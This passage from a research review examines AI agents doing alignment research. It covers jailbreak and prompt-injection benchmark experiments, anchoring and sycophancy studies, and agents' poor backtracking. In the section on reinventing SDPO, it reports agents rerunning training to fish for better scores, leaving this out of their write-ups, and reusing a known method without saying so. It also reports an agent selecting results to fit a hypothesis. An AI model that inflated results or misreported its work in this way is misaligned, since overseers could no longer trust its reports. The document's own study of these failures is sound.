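The newer model, Opus 4.8, seems a weaker explanation. It may be better at picking a promising direction on its own, which would make guidance less valuable. But it did not make the agents more varied, since unguided teams working on jailbreaks also settled into essentially one family.

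The kind of guidance could explain much of the difference between the studies. An agent given a vague direction knows where to look but has to find the idea itself, while an agent given a detailed method has one idea to carry out and may then abandon it. The studies agree more on this point than they first appear to, because Wen and colleagues also found no benefit from detailed ideas, and nobody has tried vague directions on the ten failures.

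Having every agent read the same survey may also have reduced variety. The directed weak-to-strong team showed that sharing results is not enough by itself to make agents alike, but a survey gives every agent the same recipes before the work begins. This explanation is only a guess. A direct test would use one model and compare vague, detailed and no guidance, each with and without a survey. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues report for running an agent, ten five-agent teams in each of the six conditions would cost under $60,000 over 48 hours, plus the chips for training.

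### What the benchmarks leave untested

Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because a benchmark determines whether a fix works. This only partly avoids the flawed human judgment that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because people wrote the benchmarks and decided which ones would count.

Those decisions affected the outcome more than the human ideas for methods did. Three teams worked on jailbreaks under conditions that differed only in the benchmark each team optimized for. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but its winning method brought practically no average improvement on the measures it had not optimized for. In a similar test on prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes), the winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on its own benchmark. It closed 69 percent on one unseen benchmark but only 2 percent on another, and did worse than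 the untrained model on a third. Using several benchmarks at once reduces this problem if someone has built several and their flaws differ.

People also had to anticipate bad shortcuts, such as raising the score by making the model less helpful. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to do better on ten kinds of harm at once. Their highest-scoring submission reached 48 out of 100, but it refused too many harmless requests, and a rule the researchers had set beforehand disqualified it. The best submission that passed scored 22.

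Such rules can miss some side effects. The methods reported for the ten failures all lowered measured instruction-following, by 9.5 to 12 points in half the cases. They passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

Success on unseen benchmarks is reassuring if the problem has been framed correctly, but it can't show that it has. For deception, the agents worked on models that contradict their own beliefs under pressure, which the researchers distinguish from models that lie because they were told to. The researchers deliberately chose an unseen benchmark that tests the same mechanism, and the Petri audits targeted it too. This was a sensible way to find out whether a fix generalizes, but it could not show whether some other kind of deception matters more, and the agents had no reason to look for one.

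In the study's most striking result, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the safety gap on a Petri audit covering the ten failures, close to the released model's 72 percent. A company could save a great deal of work this way. But the same limit applies here, because the model trained on Sonnet's data and the released model might still differ on failures that the audit does not cover, or after long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which the researchers did not test.

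A new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, which leaves agents of this kind nothing to optimize. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. They also suggest training a model on the record of earlier generations of AI systems to forecast which failures the next generation will have. This model would learn from failures that people had already noticed and named.

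## Experiments on anchoring, sycophancy and loss of variety in AI-assisted research

On problems without a benchmark, an agent has to rely more on what people tell it, including their guesses about the answer. Anchoring, sycophancy or homogenization could then strengthen the influence of a human framing.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first idea or number you are given. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model lies because its training rewarded pleasing answers. An anchored agent might test twenty variations of that explanation and never check whether the model didn't know the facts. If the researcher says she hopes her honesty training worked, a sycophantic agent might report an ambiguous result as a success. Homogenization is the loss of variety in ideas when many people or agents draw on the same model. Fifty research groups might ask one model how to reduce deception and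 receive much the same proposal, each believing its idea was new.

An anchored agent would stick to an early idea, even one that came from a search engine, while a sycophantic agent responds to what a person seems to want. Homogenization can occur without any suggestion from the user, because the model's own tendencies are enough to cause it.

### The order of search results

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested anchoring in ten recent models that worked as search agents. They generated small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, so that no model could know the answers from its training. One question asked who had directed the invented Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of search results contained a document that named the right person, one that named the wrong person, and an irrelevant one. Xiao and Yu changed only whether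 the right or the wrong name came first.

Agents gave the wrong name more often when that name came first. In nine of the ten models, the increase ranged from 8 to 66 percentage points, including 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model had too many missing responses to judge. When the models received all the evidence at once, Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in only one.

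The design may exaggerate the problem. Each agent could use its tools only three times, so one that searched once and opened both documents had a single source for each name, and the order may only have broken a tie. Of the five relevant documents, three supported the right name and two supported the wrong one. Real research agents can search for much longer, but they also have to stop at some point. If a field's earliest papers rank highest in a search, that ranking could determine an agent's answer when the evidence it has seen is evenly split.

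Findings about anchoring also depend on how researchers test for it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with 2,430 versions of one anchoring test that differ in model, prompt, question, anchor size, how the model encounters the anchor, and how outliers are handled. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions, so a result from one setup is weak evidence about language models in general.

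### A researcher's wrong guess

In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure of it, and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by more than 40 points in the two GPT-5.6 models, by 34 in Qwen3-Next, and by 15 to 22 in three other models. Xiao and Yu detected no drop in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

The agents went wrong at different stages. The GPT models' searches turned up much less of the evidence against the guess, probably in part because they searched for the guessed name and a keyword search returns documents that mention it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened that evidence about as often as without a guess, but sometimes still gave the wrong answer. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, accuracy rose by 30 points in GLM-5 and fell by 10.5 in MiniMax M2.5.

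Xiao and Yu note that confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy could each explain the effect. Trust would be reasonable if users usually knew more than the agent. Whatever the cause, failing to find contrary evidence is probably harder for a supervisor to catch than misjudging it, because missed evidence never appears in the agent's record.

### What agreement does to the researcher

An agreeable assistant can mislead a researcher without stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed this mathematically for a person who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the assistant's examples are representative.

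Suppose explanations A and B of a model's behavior are equally likely, and a certain result turns up in 80 percent of experiments if A is true and 20 percent if B is. A researcher who favors A asks for an example. A sycophantic assistant chooses one as though A were true, so she sees the favorable result with probability 0.8. That result raises her confidence in A from 50 to 80 percent, while the opposite result would lower it to 20 percent. On average, her confidence becomes

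0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Similarly, a colleague who favors B becomes 68 percent confident of B on average. If equal numbers of researchers start with each explanation, their average confidence in A is still 50 percent, so as a group they have learned nothing. But individually they have become surer of their own guesses, and with enough examples they will approach certainty. Batista and Griffiths proved the general result for any number of hypotheses, when people choose among them with probabilities that match their beliefs.

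They then had 557 people work with a chatbot, GPT-5.1, to find the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose new sequences.

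| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot with no instructions about sequences had much the same effect as one set up to confirm people's guesses. Praise was not the main problem. In a fifth group, whose chatbot flattered participants but had no instructions about sequences, 11.8 percent found the rule.

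The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The planned comparison between confirming and contradicting sequences found no statistically significant difference in how many people discovered the rule, and the contrast with random sequences came from an exploratory analysis. The median participant also spent only about five minutes on the study, and a professional researcher would probably be more careful. But an automated researcher chooses which experiments to run and which results to include in its summary. If it favors experiments and results that fit its supervisor's view, she could grow more confident even though every number she sees is correct.

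### Twenty analyses of one question

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), investigate whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Breznau and colleagues had earlier given the same question and international survey data to 73 teams of human researchers, whose estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each agent carried out the project twenty times, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs. In every run, it planned the study, chose the sample and statistical methods, wrote and ran the code, and stated a conclusion.

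Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from 20 randomly chosen human teams. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams in the variety of methods used, and that Claude Code exceeded them.

This conclusion depends on the measure. Alizadeh and colleagues also coded each analysis for 174 possible decisions, such as which countries to include. For each pair of analyses, they divided the number of choices the two shared by the number found in at least one. The median was about 0.45 among human analyses and among Claude Code's, but 0.70 among Codex's. Codex ran as many analyses as the human teams, but its analyses were much more alike. Both agents also varied their choice of countries less than people did.

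An analysis by Claude Code and one by Codex were typically more alike (0.55) than two human analyses were, even though different companies built the agents. Using models from several companies may therefore add less variety of method than one would hope.

In one version of the prompt, Alizadeh and colleagues tried to bias the agents by telling them they were social scientists who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. This hardly changed either agent's average estimate. Human teams with anti-immigration views had reported slightly more negative effects than neutral teams, averaging −0.013 standard deviations against −0.001. The agents did seem to change their methods, with Claude Code including more countries and Codex building more complex models. But no single change was statistically detectable, so this result is tentative.

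Another version instructed the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows how many of the twenty runs concluded that immigration reduces support.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Agent given a prior belief | 5 | 4 |
| Agent instructed to find support | 18 | 5 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that were favorable rose from 10 to 90 percent, but its estimates changed little. The share of estimates that were significantly negative went from 18.7 to 26.0 percent, which is within the margin of error. Anyone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

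Missing decision rules cannot explain most of the change in Claude Code's verdicts, although Alizadeh and colleagues say it changed them by leaving out rules for deciding when the evidence supports the hypothesis. Its plans contained such a rule in 11 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and in 8 of 20 when it had to find support. Even if all 12 runs without a rule in the second group reached a favorable verdict, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have done so too. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A rule that an agent writes after learning which answer its user wants seems to offer little protection, but one that somebody else sets beforehand, such as the limit on refusals in Chen and colleagues' largest experiment, might work better.

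This was not a clean test of sycophancy, because Claude Code was obeying the prompt. A sycophantic agent would have shifted its verdict without being told to. The prior-belief prompt comes closer, but it assigned the belief to the agent rather than the user. Favorable verdicts rose slightly under that prompt, which could easily be chance, though twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the wording of the request changed what coding agents did. They refused direct requests for significant results as misconduct, but went looking for such results when the prompt called the search uncertainty reporting.

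People's conclusions do not follow closely from their estimates either. Among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in what they concluded. The overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe is also a judgment based on mixed evidence, so it could be wrong in the same way even if every experiment behind it were sound.

### Many people using similar models

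Researchers have tested homogenization far more often. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who worked alone. Most of the studies measured how close in meaning different people's ideas, designs or texts were. According to the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), using AI made people's work more alike by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random score from the AI users would be higher than one from the others about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

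Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transportation, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Research usually involves defined problems, so the stronger effect may apply to it. A few studies also suggest that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare this to fixation, in which seeing an example limits what people think of next. If they are right, homogenization is partly anchoring on a large scale, with many people starting from similar suggestions.

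Using different models would help only if they produced different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They scored the similarity of pairs of answers, with 1 meaning practically the same. For 79 percent of combinations of model and request, the answers' average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

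Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers look more alarming than they should. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But without human answers to the same requests, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually repetitive.

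Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. According to Dolan, they found the models' answers significantly more alike than the people's. This makes it more plausible that the remaining convergence is a real property of the models, at least on short creative tasks.

In the best-known early study of research ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. All but about 200 per topic were near-duplicates of earlier ones. This may overstate the repetition, because the study used an automatic similarity score to identify duplicates, and nobody collected 4,000 human-written ideas on one topic for comparison. The model was also much weaker than today's.

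Expert reviewers gave the fully written AI proposals an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for proposals by human experts. Reviewers who each see only a few ideas can find them original even if the same ideas recur across the whole pool. Novelty ratings were also a poor guide to results. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Reviewers then scored the human ideas higher than the AI's on many measures.

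### Evidence on alignment questions

Homogenization has the strongest evidence of the three because many independent studies have found it and several compared AI with people. But the average effect is small, and most of the evidence comes from creative tasks. The effects of anchoring and sycophancy can be much larger, but they vary greatly between models and prompts. In Xiao and Yu's test, a user's wrong guess misled the GPT models but not the larger Claude models. When Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to find support, Claude Code complied and Codex mostly did not. The model versions differed between the two studies, but a model that resists one kind of pressure evidently will not always resist another.

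None of these experiments on anchoring or sycophancy used an alignment question. Safety was one of the seven topics in the 2024 study of research ideas, but only 5 of the 49 human proposals were about it, too few for a separate conclusion. The most relevant evidence on homogenization comes from Wen and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' experiments, in both of which the agents often converged on a few methods. Neither study tested whether independent human teams working on the same problem would have used more varied methods.

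Alizadeh and colleagues' design would work well for alignment. Researchers could give human teams and several companies' agents the same transcripts from an experiment on deception, chosen because experts disagree about whether the model was deceptive. They would tell some agents that their user expects a particular verdict, show others the same expectation in an old note from a stranger, and give the rest no hint. If verdicts followed only the user's expectation, that would point to sycophancy or trust in the user. If they followed the stranger's note just as closely, anchoring would be the better explanation. Researchers could measure homogenization by comparing the agents given no hint with the human teams. To separate trust from sycophancy, they could also vary how much the user seems to know, since a sycophantic agent should agree with a novice as readily as with an expert.

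## Experiments on whether AI agents abandon failing approaches

An agent that starts from a bad idea can still do good research if it notices that the idea is failing and backtracks, meaning it drops the idea and returns to an earlier choice to try something else. The hopeful prediction about automation depends on backtracking, because cheap experiments correct an inherited mistake only if someone acts on the results. Once agents run most of the research, an agent will usually have to do this.

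Some backtracking is easy: Chen and colleagues' agents switched training methods when their scores showed that another method worked better. Giving up a project's main claim after days of work is harder, especially if no score shows that another claim would do better. Two studies from 2026 gave agents research problems that required them to choose their own approach, and both found that the agents were poor at deciding what to drop and what to keep.

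### The questions of two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded what the agents wrote.

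One question, which was close to alignment, was whether developers can break down a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behavior, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. The alarm had to go off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers, and it had to use a property specific to these models.

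Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, rented chips and access to the web. It could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. Apart from one software bug that the researchers had to fix, the agents handled the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed both graders. But the graders rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1.

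Both graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when those ideas ran into difficulty.

### Narrower claims and more caveats

The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours because the first method had shown some positive results. It had planned to claim that the traits it trained would carry over to behavior it had not trained. It dropped this claim when an early test found no such effect, and began repeating the negative result on larger models. A later comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim as well. On its last day, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which also failed. This was probably the closest either agent came to starting over.

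The tables agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but did not look for a seventh. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could beat a general-purpose one. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts, although Nguyen's own experience confirmed that the signals the agent had tried do not work.

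Each agent set up an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. These reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. For example, one noted that the persona agent had picked five traits that made "the friendliest possible case" for its method. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

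The agents had ample credits left to start again. The persona agent used just over a third of its model credits and the tables agent about 40 percent. Either could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents this way. Some of the researchers describe the problem as "epistemic lock-in", while others blame a lack of creativity or poor judgment. Whatever the cause, the problem differs from the typewriter's lock-in because these agents would have lost almost nothing by changing their approach.

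### Dropping good ideas too soon

The agents gave up ambitious hypotheses very quickly, usually after small experiments on synthetic or hand-picked data, so they were not simply stubborn. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agents tested their most ambitious idea first, so rejecting ideas too early left them with the weakest one.

Some invented numbers show how little a small experiment can justify. Suppose an approach has a 20 percent chance of working. A small experiment gives a positive result 30 percent of the time if the approach works and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't. After one negative result, the probability that the approach works is

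0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

The failed experiment lowers the probability that the approach works only from 20 to 16 percent. If an agent rejects six independent approaches this way, the chance that at least one of them works is still 64 percent, compared with 74 percent before it ran any experiments. Larger experiments that detect a working approach 90 percent of the time would lower that chance to about 14 percent. An agent that concludes that nothing works after six small experiments fail is therefore probably wrong, even if it reports every result honestly.

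In alignment, this mistake could do lasting harm if later agents read the conclusion and rule out the whole research direction. Telling agents to give up sooner would make this worse, so they need better evidence about when to give up.

### A second model, and the study's limits

To check whether the model or its software had caused the first agent's problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, Codex. This agent kept trying new hypotheses for most of the run and began testing one at a larger scale only after it had used most of its credits. It ran out of money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Its experiments were again too small, and it ended with a negative result and no new contribution. It did find real data to test its alarm on, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

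Opus settled early and left its budget unspent, while Sol kept exploring until it had too little left for a proper test. Both models were bad at judging how much evidence a decision needed and what their budgets would cover.

This evidence comes from only two questions and a handful of runs. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. They also co-wrote the study, and some of the team that designed it are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and released the reviews so that others can check them.

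Other features of the design may have made backtracking less likely. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which encouraged them to turn failures into negative results. A software bug forced the tables agent to restart its session 14 times and the persona agent five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's context. The AI reviews may also have been less useful than they seem. Every draft was poor, so nobody knows whether the reviewers could recognize a good one. If they would have rejected any draft, their reviews gave the agents little to learn from.

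The study also had no human comparison group. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a person might have changed course much earlier, which is plausible but untested. The original papers were good, completed work, so comparing the agents with them leaves out projects that people spend months on and then abandon.

### Reinventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent AI training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had to invent a new method that improved on a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper in training.

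Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and Epoch credited it with 15 percent after adjusting for the slowdown. Most of the method seems to have come from earlier work that Sol already had. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so this result may understate what the model could do.

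When their methods stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, so chance made a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described at length new mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them.

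For a supervisor, write-ups like these are worse than a failure to backtrack, because they hide the lack of progress that would give people a reason to redirect the agent. Kirgis and colleagues saw the opposite behavior. Their agents readily dropped attractive claims and reported negative results. One possible explanation is that Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score, while those in the Kirgis study only had to satisfy reviewers. If so, a score helps an agent see that an approach is failing but also gives it a way to hide the failure.

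Epoch then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and based its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, without saying so. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it can invent a method or abandon a bad one.

Fable 5.1's run is more informative about backtracking. It apparently knew of SDPO too and began to implement it, but gave up after several negative experiments. People had already shown that SDPO works, so the fault probably lay in the agent's implementation or experiments. Neither model matched SDPO's published result, even with prior knowledge of the paper.

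Epoch's only target was SDPO, a human invention that is presumably better than most ideas researchers try. A low score means the agents fell short of a successful human project, as many human projects also do.

### Will newer models do better?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Kirgis and colleagues' study with models released since September 2026. They planned further tests, but with models from earlier in the year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. This suggests that the models still have weaknesses, though not necessarily in backtracking, since the tasks require many other skills.

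The best evidence on whether models improve with practice comes from Epoch AI's tests with the board game Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the part Epoch uses. Models play repeatedly and take notes. In July 2026, Epoch found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve, even over 30 games. Kirgis and colleagues cited this result as support for their own findings.

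That result is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by giving a model ten games, taking the better of its last two scores, and subtracting the score it achieves when given only two games. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports substantial improvement over ten games in Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2.

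This suggests that at least part of the weakness is temporary. Epoch had seen earlier models repeatedly try the same strategies, and an outside audit found that they left contradictions in their notes uncorrected. More capable models take better notes. More reasoning also improved the literature reviews and writing in Kirgis and colleagues' trials, but the basic failures were the same as in the early runs without it.

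Backtracking is easier in a game than in research, because each game ends with a result and the next one starts from a clean board. A research project accumulates code, drafts and half-supported claims without such a clear endpoint, so the agent has to decide for itself whether a week of poor results means the idea is bad. Kirgis and colleagues connect their agents' failures to a more general weakness of language models, which often fail to question the premise of a request. Practice at winning games may not fix that weakness. If companies train agents mainly on tasks with checkable answers, backtracking will probably improve first on outcome-gradable problems, where inherited mistakes are already easiest to correct.

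Developers might extend the improvement to other research by training agents to satisfy a reliable AI reviewer. But the reviewer would have to recognize when an unfamiliar approach deserves more time and when a familiar one doesn't. If its standards came from the existing literature, this training could make agents abandon unusual work even faster.

People can also compensate for agents' poor backtracking without waiting for better models. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but a subagent could waive the rule, and neither agent explored for that long. The researchers also asked Fable 5 to improve the agents' setup, and it made sweeping changes based on a single run. A supervisor could instead enforce the exploration rule from outside and give the question to a new agent at fixed intervals. Human fields can also be slow to abandon failing research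 programs, and the arrival of new researchers is one way they change.

Researchers could test whether new agents would help by copying a stalled project after ten hours and continuing it in three ways: with the same agent, with a new agent that reads its notes, and with a new agent that sees only the original question. If only the last group found better approaches, the earlier work would be keeping the other agents from finding them. If all three groups failed, the agents would lack either ideas or the skill to test them. Running each version ten times would cost up to $90,000 in model credits at Kirgis and colleagues' budget, plus chips and many days of expert grading.

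Even that experiment would not show whether early human choices will steer later automated research. In both studies people decided what counted as a solution, and the agents could not reply that they should be working on something else. The tables agent came nearest when it declared the required kind of alarm useless, but it had far too little evidence for that conclusion. Agents may learn to abandon failing methods well before anyone can trust them to judge that a problem is badly framed.

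## How long scientific fields have kept flawed research programmes

Scientific fields, like a stalled agent, have had to choose whether to carry on or start again, and some have taken decades to decide. Their history shows how long early choices can last when people do the research, and what eventually ends them.

### Whether staying can be rational

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made "paradigm" the usual word for a field's shared examples of good work and the problems and standards that go with them. *Chaining and the temporal dynamics of scientists' publishing behaviour* summarizes Kuhn's view that researchers normally model new work on these examples. Results that don't fit may accumulate until the field goes through a revolution and adopts a new paradigm. Kuhn thought loyalty to a paradigm was useful because a field that started over at every odd result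 would make no progress. But the paradigm also supplies the standards for judging evidence, so he saw no neutral rule for deciding when loyalty has become unreasonable.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a standard for judging research programs. In his account, a program has a hard core of claims that researchers protect and a belt of supporting assumptions that they adjust when results go wrong. He called a program progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

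Lakatos still allowed researchers to stay with a degenerating program, provided they were honest about its record, because such programs sometimes recover. In 1815, for example, William Prout proposed that every atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute this for a century, until scientists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights near 35 and 37. Paul Feyerabend objected that researchers can't use a standard without a time limit to decide when to quit. A supervisor could ask an agent whether its latest adjustment predicted anything new, but Lakatos doesn't say how many adjustments can fail this test before the project should end.

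### What happens after a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm to group papers by content into 3,076 narrow subfields around these researchers' recent work, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields around scientists who were still alive.

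After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison subfields, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Most of the increase came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. The increase was largest, at about 38 percent, among papers that reached the top 1 percent by citations.

The newcomers worked on the subfield's usual questions using ideas from elsewhere. The number of their papers that cited no work from the subfield rose by 14 percent, while the number that cited such work did not increase.

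Few of the scientists who died had directly controlled funding or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three had sat on US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant panels, and three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. In the most eminent scientists' subfields, work by outsiders grew by about 14 percent where no collaborator sat on an NIH panel, and did not grow detectably where one did. Unlike the main result, this comparison is only a correlation.

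These effects are moderate, and they don't show that the dead scientists were wrong. The new papers seldom overturned earlier work, and the newcomers wrote correspondingly less in other fields. The most useful finding for automated research is probably that the newcomers drew on ideas from outside the field. AI agents may not be deterred by a prominent scientist, but a new generation of agents that learns from the same papers as the last one would lack much of what made these outsiders valuable.

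### Large fields and their central papers

Automation could also make a field much larger. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied how size affects a field, using 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. The table shows their fitted predictions for a small field and a very large one. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on.

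| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in consecutive years | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Median time for a successful paper from 1980 to join the most-cited 0.1 percent | 9 years | Less than 1 year |

In very large fields, new papers rarely join the most-cited group, and the few that do join it do so almost immediately. Chu and Evans suggest that this happens because overloaded readers understand new work by relating it to papers they already know, and because no new idea holds attention long enough to spread when too many arrive together.

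The most-cited papers also received a larger share of citations as the field grew. In electrical engineering, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published about 100,000. In the simplest urn model, expected shares stay constant as a field grows, so this increase looks more like the stronger attraction that produces lock-in. But citations are only a rough guide to what people work on. A 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein has been molecular biology's most cited since 1982, even though the field has kept advancing.

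The study also can't establish that size causes the pattern, since fields usually get older as they grow, although the association with size remained after Chu and Evans accounted for time. If the pattern arises mainly because readers are overloaded, agents that can read every paper might avoid it. But they would need to search for unfamiliar work, and the people supervising them would still be overloaded.

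### Candidate genes for depression

Depression is partly heritable. In the 1990s, testing the whole genome was too expensive, so researchers chose "candidate genes" that seemed likely to matter. Their favorite was SLC6A4, which helps move serotonin into brain cells. Over two decades, researchers published at least 450 papers on it, according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

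Early attempts to repeat the first findings gave inconsistent results. To explain this, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed in 2003 that a short version of the gene made people more vulnerable to depression after stressful events. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. Other researchers suggested that different variants in the same genes were responsible. In Lakatos's terms, these proposals adjusted the protective belt around the core idea that a few known genes have large effects.

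Contrary evidence appeared as early as 2005, when a study drawing on about 100,000 people found no link between the gene and depression. The number of papers on the subject still quadrupled over the next decade. In 2009, Risch and colleagues pooled the studies on stress and again found no link, according to The Carlat Report's *Role of depression risk gene questioned*. The following year, another team reanalyzed the evidence and concluded that the link was real after all, according to Discover. *Citation bias and selective focus on positive findings* (2016) reports that researchers also cited negative studies less often than positive ones. In 2017, many of the groups with data ran identical analyses on a combined 40,000 or so people and found no evidence that the gene changes the effect of stress, according to WashU Medicine.

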